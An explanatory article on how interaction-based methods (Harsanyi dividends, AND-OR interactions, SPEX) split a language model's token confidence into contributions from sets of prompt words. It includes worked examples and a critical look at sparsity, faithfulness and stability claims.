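# Explaining a Language Model's Confidence by Interactions Between Input Tokens

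## What is being explained when we explain a model's confidence?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and selects the next token from that distribution. If it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", which had a probability of 0.98, we can ask which parts of the prompt made that probability so high.

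Interaction-based explanation splits a model's confidence into contributions from sets of one or more words in the prompt. Its proponents claim that a few such sets account for nearly all of the confidence. Two research groups have developed the idea for language models. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University works with logical AND and OR relations between words. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a Fourier transform to handle long prompts in two methods called SPEX and ProxySPEX.

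Both groups change the prompt, run the model again and observe the output, rather than examining particular neurons or circuits. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask "what combinations of inputs matter?" and leave it to other methods to explain how the network computes with those inputs.

### The score

Zhang's group does not usually explain the probability itself. For a prompt x and a target token with probability p, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, define the confidence score as the log-odds of the token:

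v(x) = log[ p / (1 − p) ]

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, 0.9 gives about 2.2, and 0.99 gives about 4.6. Probabilities below 0.5 give negative scores, so 0.1 gives about −2.2.

Log-odds suit an explanation that adds up contributions because they have no upper limit, whereas probabilities stop at 1. Adding c to the score multiplies the odds by e^c. In one example from Lou and colleagues, the words "strong" and "spatial" together contribute 0.87 to the score of the target token "variation". That multiplies the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a token's probability from 50% to roughly 70%, but from 95% only to about 98%. Near 100%, even a small rise in probability takes a large increase in the score, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds slightly more to the score than going from 50% to 90%.

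"Confidence" here always means confidence in a target token, and researchers choose that token differently. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses the next token that the model predicts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, whether or not the model picks it. When the model answers incorrectly, the second paper's score therefore measures support for an answer the model did not give.

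Many answers run to several tokens. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), a study of legal judgments from Zhang's group, handles these by adding up one log-odds term per token:

v(x) = Σ_t log[ p_t / (1 − p_t) ]

Here p_t is the probability of the t-th answer token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The sum is easy to compute, but it is not the log-odds of the whole answer. For a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the terms are about 2.2 and 1.4, so the score is about 3.6. The probability of producing both tokens is 0.72, and the log-odds of 0.72 are only about 0.9. The score also depends on the number of tokens, which makes short and long answers hard to compare. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, scores about 22, although the probability of producing all ten is about 35%.

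For sentiment classification, the Berkeley group's *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) explains the logit of the positive class, which is the network's raw output for that class before conversion to a probability. This logit can rise without raising the probability if the logits of the competing classes rise with it. For generated text, the group uses the negative log-perplexity of the original output, which is the average log-probability per token of the model's answer to the full prompt. It is about −0.16 for the two-token answer above and can never exceed 0. Because it is an average, it does not grow with length the way the sum of log-odds does.

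So the quantity being explained is a choice, and Zhang and colleagues write that the researcher can specify it manually. Two explanations of the same answer may differ only because one splits log-odds and the other splits perplexity, and I would not draw conclusions from such a difference.

### What the score leaves out

A model can also write "I am 90% sure" in its reply, but that sentence is itself generated text. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) points out that when a model writes "95%", the tokens "9" and "5" each come from their own probability distribution. One could in principle explain why the model wrote "9" rather than "6", but that explanation would have a different target.

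Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe token probabilities, stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging as separate signals that are "not interchangeable". The stated numbers are also coarse. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on three yes-or-no benchmarks. In every model and benchmark combination they kept, stated confidence gave an operator between 1 and 13 distinct levels at which to set a threshold. There is also some evidence that the network represents accuracy and stated confidence separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal signals for whether an answer is accurate and for stated confidence lie in nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

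Token probabilities can also change with the prompt, even when the answer stays the same. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, fixed a set of answers from five open models on four question-answering datasets and changed only the text in front of each answer. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Their accuracy was the same in both cases. An explanation of a confidence score therefore explains the score under one exact wording of the prompt, including the text around the question.

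A model is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the answers to which it gives 90% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a large collection of answers, so it can't be measured from a single prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

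Interaction-based explanation works on one prompt at a time and doesn't take into account whether the model's answer is correct. If a model gives a score of 0.97 to the wrong dose of a drug, the method splits that score into contributions from the words of the prompt, exactly as it would for the right dose. The explanation can show why the score is high, but it doesn't show that the model is right to be confident. A reader may well spot something suspicious, such as heavy reliance on an irrelevant phrase, but needs outside knowledge to judge that the phrase is irrelevant. In the legal study, for example, 16 legal experts and volunteers had to mark which phrases of each case should bear on the verdict.

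Readers also cannot assume that a model is well calibrated. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, but the later training that turns them into assistants makes calibration worse. They reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They describe the review as illustrative rather than exhaustive.

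### Turning a prompt into a function on subsets

To find out which words a score depends on, researchers remove words and see how the score changes. They first divide the prompt into n input variables, units that they keep or remove as a whole. A variable can be a token, a word, a phrase or a sentence. Qin and colleagues prefer words to tokens because models split words differently. For example, Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into two tokens, while Qwen3-8B treats it as one. Kang and colleagues use whole sentences for question answering over several Wikipedia articles.

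The variables often do not cover the whole prompt. Lou and colleagues pick ten meaningful words at random from each prompt. Qin and colleagues use the words of the question and the answer options, and leave the surrounding template ("Answers:", "A.", "B." and so on) in place as background. The explanation cannot assign the fixed text's contribution to any variable.

A removed variable needs a replacement, called the baseline. Zhang and colleagues replace each removed token's embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network, with a fixed vector that stands for no information. Qin and colleagues use a special mask token, and the legal study uses trained baseline vectors. None of these options is neutral by definition. Qin and colleagues note that zeros or averages can introduce artificial information, such as grey patches in an image, and they claim that a mask token avoids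 this problem. The dispute over faithfulness includes whether masked prompts are a fair test.

We choose a set S of variables to keep, replace all the others with the baseline, run the model, and record the score of the same target token as before. We then repeat this with other sets. Each variable is either kept or masked, so n variables give 2^n masked states: 64 for six words, 1,024 for ten, and over a million for twenty.

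Throughout, x_S denotes the prompt that keeps the variables in S and masks the rest. If N is the set of all variables, x_N is the original prompt, and x_∅ is the prompt with every variable masked but any background text left in place. Papers differ on this convention. Kang and colleagues let S stand for the masked words, while Butler and colleagues, from the same Berkeley group, let it stand for the kept ones. Lou and colleagues define S as the masked words in their preliminaries but use it for the kept words in their experiments. Anyone comparing formulas across papers should check the convention first, because swapping it can change signs.

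Once the prompt, the target token and the baseline are fixed, the model can be treated as a function that takes a subset of the prompt's words and returns a number, v(x_S). The methods explain this function. It is specific to one prompt and one prediction, so a word that matters in one prompt may not matter in another. Lou and colleagues caution that their analysis of one target token may miss much of what happens in multi-step reasoning or long answers. They were also limited to open models of moderate size because the analysis requires running so many masked states.

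### Why one score per word can mislead

The best-known explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, give each input variable a single importance score. Kang and colleagues use a line from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress", to show how this can go wrong. A sentiment classifier rates the line as positive, and methods that score words one by one give positive scores to both "never" and "fails".

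That result arises because both words help make the sentence a compliment. But a reader who sees a positive score beside "fails" will wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as praise. When Kang and colleagues mask "never", leaving "Her acting ___ fails to impress", the classifier's prediction changes from positive to negative, even though "fails" is still there.

"Fails" supports a positive verdict when "never" comes before it and counts against one when "never" is missing. No single score for "fails" can capture both effects, however it is calculated, so the explanation needs a separate score for the pair.

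An interaction is the part of the score that a set of variables contributes jointly, beyond what the smaller groups within it contribute. In the review, we would expect "fails" to have a negative effect of its own, and the pair "never" and "fails" to have a positive effect large enough to outweigh it. This is an AND interaction because the pair's effect is added to the score only when both words are present. Idioms work the same way. Qin and colleagues give the example "He is a green hand", where "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, though neither word does alone.

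Other words can substitute for each other. In "The service was terrible and the food was awful", another example from Qin and colleagues, either "terrible" or "awful" is enough to signal a complaint, and adding the other changes little. An OR interaction represents this by adding its effect to the score when at least one variable in its set is present. Interactions of both kinds can have negative effects. In a prompt that Lou and colleagues analysed, the OR interaction between "fly" and "airspace" contributed −0.53 to the score of the target token "rules", so the presence of either word cut the odds of "rules" by about two fifths.

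The order of an interaction is the number of variables in it. A word acting alone has order 1, and "never" with "fails" has order 2. Low-order interactions often read like phrases, which is much of their appeal. An interaction of order 8 in a ten-word input is just as well defined, but much harder for a person to understand.

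## How can a score be split exactly into interactions?

To calculate an interaction, we start with single words and work up to larger sets. The effect of a single word i is the difference between its score alone and the score of the fully masked prompt:

I({i}) = v(x_{i}) − v(x_∅)

For a pair, we take the score with both words present, then subtract the background score v(x_∅) and the two single-word effects. This simplifies to

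I({i, j}) = v(x_{i,j}) − v(x_{i}) − v(x_{j}) + v(x_∅)

The last term has a plus sign because both single-word scores already include the background, so subtracting the two of them removes it once too often. Carrying on in the same way to larger sets gives the general formula:

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T)

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and the sum covers every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The sum adds the score for T if T leaves out an even number of the words in S, and subtracts it otherwise. A three-word effect combines eight scores, and a ten-word effect combines 1,024.

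### The Harsanyi dividend

Game theorists call I(S) the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. A cooperative game assigns every group of players a number called its worth. If Ann can earn 1 alone, Bob can earn 2 alone and together they can earn 5, the dividend of their partnership is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2. In a prompt, the words are the players and v(x_S) is the worth of the group S.

As Dehez explains in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (2015), Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that any cooperative game is a weighted sum of "unanimity games". A unanimity game assigns 1 to any group that contains every member of a given set T, and 0 to any other group, so it is an AND condition. Harsanyi later interpreted the weights as dividends for each group to share among its members. Splitting each dividend equally gives each member's Shapley value, the basis of SHAP.

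Harsanyi had already worked on many-player bargaining in his Stanford thesis, *A Bargaining Model for the Cooperative n-Person Game*, which Kenneth Arrow supervised. RePEc's economics database entry, *John C. Harsanyi*, dates the degree to 1958, but the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* dates it to 1959. Dehez dates the dividend to 1959, and Zhang's group cites Harsanyi's 1963 article on a simplified bargaining model.

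In combinatorics, the same formula is called the Möbius transform. It turns a function on subsets into a list of weights, and adding the weights recovers the function. *Values of Games for Information Decomposition* (2022) describes the dividends as the coordinates of a game, with the unanimity games as the axes. For a given function, "Harsanyi dividend", "Möbius coefficient" and "AND interaction" therefore refer to the same number.

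Game theorists often add conditions that a language model may not meet. For example, Dehez assumes that two separate groups never lose by combining, but adding a word to a prompt can easily lower the score. The dividend formula does not need this assumption. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) notes that the function "need not be additive, monotonic, or anything else".

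Zhang's group applied the formula to neural networks in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021). In *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023), Shen, Cheng and colleagues applied it to OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, using the model's padding token as the baseline.

### A worked example

The review phrase "never fails to impress" is short enough to work through by hand, with "never", "fails" and "impress" as the three input variables. The scores below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

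| Words kept | Score (invented) | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | |
| never | −1 | −1 |
| fails | −2 | −2 |
| impress | 2 | 2 |
| never, fails | 1 | 4 |
| never, impress | 0 | −1 |
| fails, impress | 0 | 0 |
| never, fails, impress | 3 | 1 |

The background score is 0, so each single-word effect equals the score of that word alone. The pairs follow from the pair formula:

- never and fails: 1 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 4
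- never and impress: 0 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −1
- fails and impress: 0 − (−2) − 2 + 0 = 0

For the triple, we add the full score, subtract the three pair scores, add the three single-word scores and subtract the background:

3 − 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) + (−2) + 2 − 0 = 1

To rebuild the score of the whole phrase, we add all seven effects to the background:

0 − 1 − 2 + 2 + 4 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 3

We can use the same list to calculate the scores in the other rows. For example, masking "impress" removes every effect that involves it, which leaves −1 − 2 + 4 = 1, the score for "never" and "fails".

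The effects also explain why "fails" can lower or raise the score. Adding it to a prompt changes the score by its own effect plus its interactions with the words already there. If only "impress" is there, the change is −2 + 0 = −2, and the score falls from 2 to 0. If "never" is there too, the change is −2 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the score rises from 0 to 3.

Each AND effect applies when every word outside its set is masked. The joint effect of "never" and "fails" is 4 without "impress" and 5 with it, because the triple adds 1. Likewise, the pair effect of 0 for "fails" and "impress" means only that the two words add up independently while "never" is masked. They can still interact in the full sentence.

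### Why the effects always add up

The invented scores are not a lucky case. For every set S,

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{∅≠T⊆S} I(T)

This is the exact form of what Zhang's group calls universal matching. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, give a short proof. We add up I(T) over all subsets T of S, replace each I(T) with its definition, and collect the terms that contain the same score v(x_L):

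Σ_{T⊆S} I(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} v(x_L) · Σ_{T: L⊆T⊆S} (−1)^{|T|−|L|}

The inner sum counts, with plus and minus signs, how often v(x_L) appears. Let k be the number of variables that are in S but not in L. Each T in the inner sum consists of L plus some m of those k variables. There are C(k, m) ways to choose them, and each choice has the sign (−1)^m, so by the binomial theorem the inner sum is

Σ_{m=0}^{k} C(k, m) (−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k

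The inner sum is 0 whenever k is at least 1. When k is 0, L equals S and the inner sum is 1, so every score cancels except v(x_S). The formula gives I(∅) = v(x_∅) for the empty set, and writing that term separately produces the identity.

In the example, the score of "never" alone cancels when we rebuild the score for "never" and "fails", because it appears with a plus sign in its own effect and with a minus sign in the pair effect.

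Ren and colleagues subtract the background score v(x_∅) from every score, which makes I(∅) zero, whereas Shen and colleagues keep it as the effect of the empty set. All other effects are the same either way, because their formulas have as many plus signs as minus signs, so a constant subtracted from every score cancels out.

Only one set of AND effects satisfies the identity for a given set of scores. The fully masked prompt determines the constant, each one-word prompt then determines one single-word effect, each two-word prompt determines one pair effect, and so on up to the full prompt. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) states that the effects are unique for any function on subsets. If researchers use only AND effects, their choice of score, variables and baseline therefore determines every effect.

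Ren and colleagues also expand a smooth network's output around the baseline as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the inputs. I(S) collects the terms that involve every variable in S and no others. If a toy network computed 3a + 2ab, with baselines of zero, 3a would be the effect of a alone and 2ab the interaction between a and b.

### OR interactions

AND effects are clumsy when words can stand in for each other. Suppose that in the earlier complaint about terrible service and awful food, the score for "this is a complaint" is 0 with neither "terrible" nor "awful", and 2 with either or both. The AND formula then gives +2 to each word and −2 to the pair. These effects add up correctly, but a reader could take the −2 to mean that the two words work against each other, when the second word is only redundant. A single OR interaction with an effect of +2 describes the same scores.

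An OR effect is absent only when every word in its set is masked. We can therefore calculate it with almost the same formula, by tracking the masked words instead of the kept ones:

I_or(S) = − Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v_or(x_{N∖L})

Here x_{N∖L} is the prompt with only the variables in L masked, and v_or is the part of the score that OR interactions explain. In the complaint example, we can let v_or be the whole score. The formula starts with a minus sign because masking the whole set removes the effect. For "terrible" and "awful", it gives −(2 − 2 − 2 + 0) = 2. For "terrible" alone it gives 0, because masking "terrible" while "awful" remains does not change the score. OR effects measure how the score changes as we remove words from the full prompt, rather than as we add words to a fully masked one, which is what AND effects measure.

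The proof for AND effects carries over. Applied to the masked words, it gives

v_or(x_T) = v_or(x_N) − Σ_{∅≠S⊆N∖T} I_or(S)

That is, we start from the full prompt and subtract the effect of every set whose words are all masked. If T is empty, we subtract every OR effect and arrive at v_or(x_∅). Taking the difference between the two cases leaves only the sets that still have at least one word present:

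v_or(x_T) = v_or(x_∅) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S)

The saving from OR effects grows quickly with the number of substitutes. Suppose a score is 1 when at least one of ten tokens is present and 0 when none is. To find the AND effect of a non-empty set S, we add up the signs of all its subsets except the empty one, whose score is 0. The signs of all the subsets, including the empty one, add up to zero. The empty set's sign is (−1)^|S|, so the others add up to −(−1)^|S|. Each token on its own therefore has an effect of +1, each pair −1, each triple +1, and so on.

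All 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 possible AND effects are nonzero. On the full prompt, 512 effects of +1 and 511 of −1 add up to a score of 1. A single OR interaction of order 10, with an effect of 1, gives the right score for every masked state. Ren and colleagues describe a visual version of this problem, in which a network recognises sky if any one of several patches is blue.

OR interactions have the opposite weakness. If the score were 1 only when all ten tokens were present, one AND interaction would describe it, but describing it with OR interactions alone would require 1,023 of them. Ordinary prompts can contain both kinds of relation.

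### The same score has many AND-OR splits

To use both kinds of interaction, Zhang's group divides the score of every masked state into two parts:

v(x_T) = v_and(x_T) + v_or(x_T)

The AND formula applies to v_and and the OR formula to v_or. Adding the two identities gives the combined decomposition, which Qin and colleagues also derive:

v(x_T) = v(x_∅) + Σ_{∅≠S⊆T} I_and(S) + Σ_{S∩T≠∅} I_or(S)

The model outputs only the total, so nothing in its output determines how much belongs to each part. In their 2026 paper, Lou and colleagues write the split as

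v_and(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) + γ_T

v_or(x_T) = 0.5 v(x_T) − γ_T

where γ_T can be a different number for each masked state. Whatever its value, γ_T cancels when we add the two parts, so the total stays exact. With ten words there are 1,024 scores to match, and 2,046 effects plus a constant with which to match them. Infinitely many combinations work.

For single words, part of this freedom is trivial, because "all of the words in {terrible} are present" and "at least one of the words in {terrible} is present" mean the same thing. For larger sets it can change how an explanation reads. Each row below is an exact explanation of the invented complaint scores:

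| Split | AND: terrible | AND: awful | AND: the pair | OR: the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| OR only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Half of each | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A perverse choice | −4 | −4 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, one word gives −4 + 6 = 2 and both words give −4 − 4 + 4 + 6 = 2, which match the scores. A reader who saw only that row would conclude that "terrible" and "awful" each count against the sentence being a complaint. All the rows fit the scores equally well, so the fit gives no reason to prefer one over another.

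A further rule must therefore select the split. Zhang's group looks for the split whose effects have the smallest total absolute size. Here that is the OR-only row, with a total of 2 against 6 for AND only. This preference for short explanations is sensible, but it comes from the researchers, not from the model. The earlier examples depend on it, both the 0.87 for "strong" and "spatial" and the −0.53 for "fly" and "airspace". Under another rule, the same pairs could have effects of a different size, or even the opposite sign, with no loss of accuracy. AND effects are unique only after someone has fixed v_and, so their uniqueness does not rule this out.

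### Any function splits exactly

The reconstruction proof works for any list of 2^n numbers, whether or not they come from a language model. To illustrate, we can replace the eight scores in the "never fails to impress" table, from top to bottom, with the first eight digits of π: 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6.

The background is now 3. The single-word effects are −2 for "never", 1 for "fails" and −2 for "impress". The pair effects, in the same order as before, are 3, 10 and 0, and the triple has an effect of −7. They rebuild the last digit:

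3 − 2 + 1 − 2 + 3 + 10 + 0 − 7 = 6

They also reproduce the other seven digits. Someone who did not know where the scores came from would report a strong positive interaction between "never" and "impress", and could show that the explanation had no error on any masked state, even though it would be meaningless.

A perfect match that uses all the effects is therefore no evidence that a model combines words in the way the explanation describes. This is easy to miss when Shen and colleagues label the exact identity "Faithfulness", since it would hold even if the model's outputs were replaced with digits of π. They separately state a "Sparsity" property, that a few salient interactions are enough to estimate the outputs on all masked inputs, and only this property could be false for a given model.

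In *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe universal matching as proof that a small number of interactions can approximate the network on all 2^n masked inputs. In the theorem itself, the model's score exactly equals the sum of all the interaction effects. The sum becomes an approximation only when the small effects are dropped. This step depends on most effects being small, which the exact equality does not guarantee.

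Random scores would fail the test of sparsity. An effect of order k adds and subtracts 2^k scores, so if the noise in the scores is independent, Ren and colleagues point out, its variance in the effect is 2^k times its variance in one score. For an effect of order 10, the variance is 1,024 times as large and the standard deviation 32 times as large. A table of random scores therefore produces large effects, particularly at high orders, and very few near zero. Allowing OR effects as well gives more terms to choose from, but an exact fit to 1,024 unrelated scores still generally takes about 1,024 terms.

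A simple scoring rule can also fail to give a sparse set of effects. In another case from Ren and colleagues, the score is +1 when the number of words present is odd and −1 when it is even. An AND effect of order k then has size 2^k and is positive for odd k and negative for even k. For ten words, the largest effect is −1,024, although the score is always +1 or −1. All 1,023 effects are non-zero, and the smallest have size 2.

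A decomposition is therefore informative about a language model only if it needs few terms. A complete AND decomposition for ten words replaces 1,024 scores with 1,023 effects and a constant, which is no shorter than the original table. If 50 effects reproduced those scores closely, the explanation would be about twenty times shorter, and random scores would almost never allow that. The omitted effects would also have to be small in total, not just individually. Dropping 900 AND effects of 0.01 each, all with the same sign, would change the score of the full prompt by 9.

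## How are sparse interactions extracted from a real model?

Zhang's group first runs the model on every masked version of a prompt, then searches for the AND-OR split with the smallest total effect. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, illustrate this with the sentence "A stitch in time saves nine". Its six tokens give 64 masked states. They mask tokens using a special token's embedding as the baseline, run the model on all 64 states, and record the log-odds of the target for each. The remaining steps are arithmetic on these 64 numbers and don't require running the model again.

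### Choosing about ten words

In one experiment, Chen and colleagues gave LLaMA and OPT-1.3B the first 30 or so words of documents from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and explained each model's prediction of the next word. They randomly chose ten words with a clear meaning, skipping stop words such as pronouns, and left all the other words in place. If a chosen word had several tokens, they masked those tokens together.

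Zhang and colleagues instead pick ten meaningful words or phrases by hand from each of 100 sentences on subjects such as monetary policy and public health.

The number stays near ten because each extra variable doubles the work. Chen and colleagues report an average of 46.61 seconds per prompt for the LLaMA and OPT-1.3B pair. If the time grows in proportion to the number of masked states, longer lists of variables soon become impractical:

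| Variables | Masked states | Possible AND and OR effects | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,046 | 47 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,150 | 13 hours |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 2,147,483,646 | 1.5 years |

Faster hardware would shorten these times, but they would still double with each added token. Zhang and colleagues called it intractable to compute every masked state of an image divided into 25 blocks, so they merged neighbouring blocks to reduce the number to 13. The Berkeley methods sample masked states instead of computing all of them.

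### Finding the split

The score splits into v_and(x_T), which is half the score plus an adjustable number, and v_or(x_T), which is half the score minus that number. The symbol for this number is p, γ or θ, depending on the paper. Choosing the split means choosing a value of θ_T for each masked state.

The two papers also treat the background score v(x_∅) differently. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the empty set an AND term and an OR term that sum to v(x_∅). Lou and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on memorisation and reasoning, add v(x_∅) as a separate constant on top of the two parts. Since the two parts already add up to the whole score, this counts the background twice unless it is zero. Subtracting v(x_∅) from every score before the split, and adding it back at the end, avoids the double counting.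 We can then set θ to zero for the fully masked prompt, because adding the same constant to every θ_T doesn't change the effects of non-empty sets. This leaves 1,023 values of θ to choose for a ten-word prompt.

The search chooses them to minimise

Σ_{S≠∅} |I_and(S)| + Σ_{S≠∅} |I_or(S)|

Statisticians call this sum of absolute values an L1 penalty. Chen and colleagues minimise it by gradient descent. They compute the effects, adjust each θ_T slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeat until the total stops falling.

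The complaint about terrible service and awful food shows why this tends to produce zeros. Its score was 0 with neither word and 2 with either or both. Suppose we give the OR interaction between the two words an effect of t. To keep all the scores exact, each word's own AND effect must then be 2 − t, and the AND effect of the pair must be t − 2. The total is

3|2 − t| + |t|

The total falls steadily from 6 at t = 0 to a minimum of 2 at t = 2, where all three AND effects are zero, and then rises again.

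If we penalised squares instead, the total would be 3(2 − t)² + t², which is smallest at t = 1.5. The AND effects would then be 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so all four effects would be nonzero. Squaring barely penalises small effects. Cutting an effect from 0.1 to 0 lowers the total by only 0.01, while cutting one from 5.1 to 5 lowers it by 1.01. With absolute values, both cuts lower the total by 0.1, so reducing a small effect to zero helps as much as trimming a large one by the same amount.

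Minimising the number of non-zero effects would be a more direct way to find a short list, but there are too many combinations of 2,046 effects to try. The L1 penalty is much easier to minimise. However, it favours short lists for any table of scores, so some of the brevity may come from the method rather than the model.

### Noise and tolerance

The noise that concerns Chen and colleagues is small, patternless variation in a language model's scores from one masked prompt to the next. Repeated runs on the same masked prompt give much the same score. Ren and colleagues pointed out that the noise variance grows by a factor of 2^|S| in an AND effect of order |S|, and Chen and colleagues prove the same for OR effects.

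Suppose the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.05, which would move a probability of 50% by about one percentage point. The noise in an effect then has a standard deviation of 0.07 for a single word, 0.1 for a pair, 0.8 for a set of eight words and 1.6 for a set of ten. That 1.6 is almost twice the effect of "strong" and "spatial" on the score of "variation", which was 0.87.

AND-OR interactions can reproduce any table of scores, including such noise, although Chen and colleagues write that noise of this kind "cannot be modeled as AND-OR interactions". Reproducing it takes hundreds of effects, however, and the high-order ones can be large.

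Li and Zhang address this by adding a small adjustable error to the score of every masked state and searching for the errors and the split together. No error may exceed 5% of |v(x_N) − v(x_∅)|, the difference between the scores of the full and fully masked prompts. If those scores are 5 and −1, for example, each score can move by up to 0.3 in either direction.

This lets the search adjust effects most where noise distorts them most. An order-10 AND effect depends on 1,024 scores, so errors of 0.3 in each could together shift it by as much as 307. A single-word effect depends on two scores, so the same errors could shift it by at most 0.6. But the search can also remove a small effect that the model really has. An AND interaction among all ten words changes only the score of the full prompt, so the search can remove an effect of up to 0.3 by adjusting that one score.

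Chen and colleagues use a tighter limit of 2%. In their August 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues keep that figure but state the problem more simply. They drop θ and search over the effects directly:

minimise Σ_S |I_and(S)| + |I_or(S)|

subject to |h(x_T) − v(x_T)| ≤ ε for every masked state T

Here h is the surrogate, the sum of all the effects that a masked prompt triggers. The effects determine v_and and v_or, so the search no longer needs a separate θ.

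The tolerance ε is 2% of the average of |v(x_N) − v(x_∅)| across prompts, so the same tolerance applies to very different kinds of prompts. If the score changes by 5 on average, ε is 0.1. For a prompt whose score changes by only 0.5, this allows errors of up to 20% of the change.

Any list of effects that satisfies the constraint matches every masked state to within ε. Because the search requires this close match, only the length of the list is a finding. The guarantee applies only to the complete list. Zhang and colleagues then keep just the 100 largest effects and add a constant to make up for the ones they drop, but individual errors can still exceed ε.

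### Two runs, two explanations

Chen and colleagues tested whether the L1 search gives the same result from different starting values of θ. They ran it from two random sets of starting values on the same sentence and the same BERT model, an older language model that they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They then compared the 100 largest AND effects across the two runs, and did the same for the OR effects.

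| Model | AND interactions in both lists | OR interactions in both lists |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

Some of this overlap would occur by chance. Ten variables have 1,023 possible AND interactions, so two random lists of 100 would share about 10% of their entries, and the AND interactions from the smaller BERT barely exceeded that. Lists of 100 include many small effects, which are the least likely to match, but Chen and colleagues also show a sentence where the five largest effects differ between runs.

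They attribute this to separate local minima with similar totals. That can't be quite right for the L1 objective as they write it. Each effect is a linear expression in θ, and a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. Either several splits tie for the smallest total, or the search stopped before reaching the minimum.

Some splits certainly tie. For example, a single-word effect of 2 has the same penalty whether it is counted as an AND effect, an OR effect or 1 of each, but the explanation means the same thing in every case. Stopping the optimization early would be more worrying, because traces of the random starting values would remain in the split, and the AND and OR formulas would amplify them as they amplify noise.

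Li and Zhang usually start θ and the errors at zero, which makes the resulting list repeatable. But it may not be the only good list, because other splits could have almost the same total, and starting from zero every time wouldn't reveal them.

### Interactions that several models share

Chen and colleagues try to narrow the choice by bringing in other models. If several models learned the same task, they argue, an interaction that appears in all of them is more likely to be a real pattern than a quirk of one model. They extract interactions from all the models together and, for each set of words, penalise only the largest effect in any model:

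Σ_S max_i |I_and^(i)(S)| + Σ_S max_i |I_or^(i)(S)|

The index i runs over the models. Suppose two models each have a single effect of size 2. The penalty is 2 if both effects belong to the same set of words and 4 if they belong to different sets. The search therefore favors splits in which the models' effects belong to the same sets.

On its own, this rule does not penalize a model's effect if another model has a larger one for the same set, so the search can fill the explanation with redundant effects. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues add the ordinary L1 total for all the models, multiplied by a weight α between 0 and 1. They also give the models a common θ_T for each masked state and allow each model to depart from it by at most half its average score change.

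They compared this method with the L1 search on each model separately and with the plain Harsanyi dividend, which uses only AND effects and needs no search. The tests covered the two BERT models on sentiment, LLaMA and OPT-1.3B on next-word prediction, and two image classifiers on handwritten digits.

The joint method found a larger proportion of shared interactions than the separate L1 search, but its explanations were slightly less sparse. It did better than the plain dividends on both sharing and sparsity. For one input sentence that Chen and colleagues examine in detail, the two BERT models shared 25 of their 50 largest interactions under the joint method and 16 under the separate search. Two random lists of 50 would share about one, so the overlap was well above chance even under the separate search. The improvement was smaller for LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, whose interactions were already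 similar without the joint search.

Part of the improvement comes from the design of the method, which optimizes for agreement between the two models and is then evaluated on that agreement. A third model not used in the search would give a cleaner test. The method also defines agreement loosely. Its penalty ignores signs, so an effect of +2 in one model and −2 in the other is penalized no more than +2 in both. Zhang and colleagues later set a stricter standard, counting an AND interaction as shared only if it has the same sign in both models.

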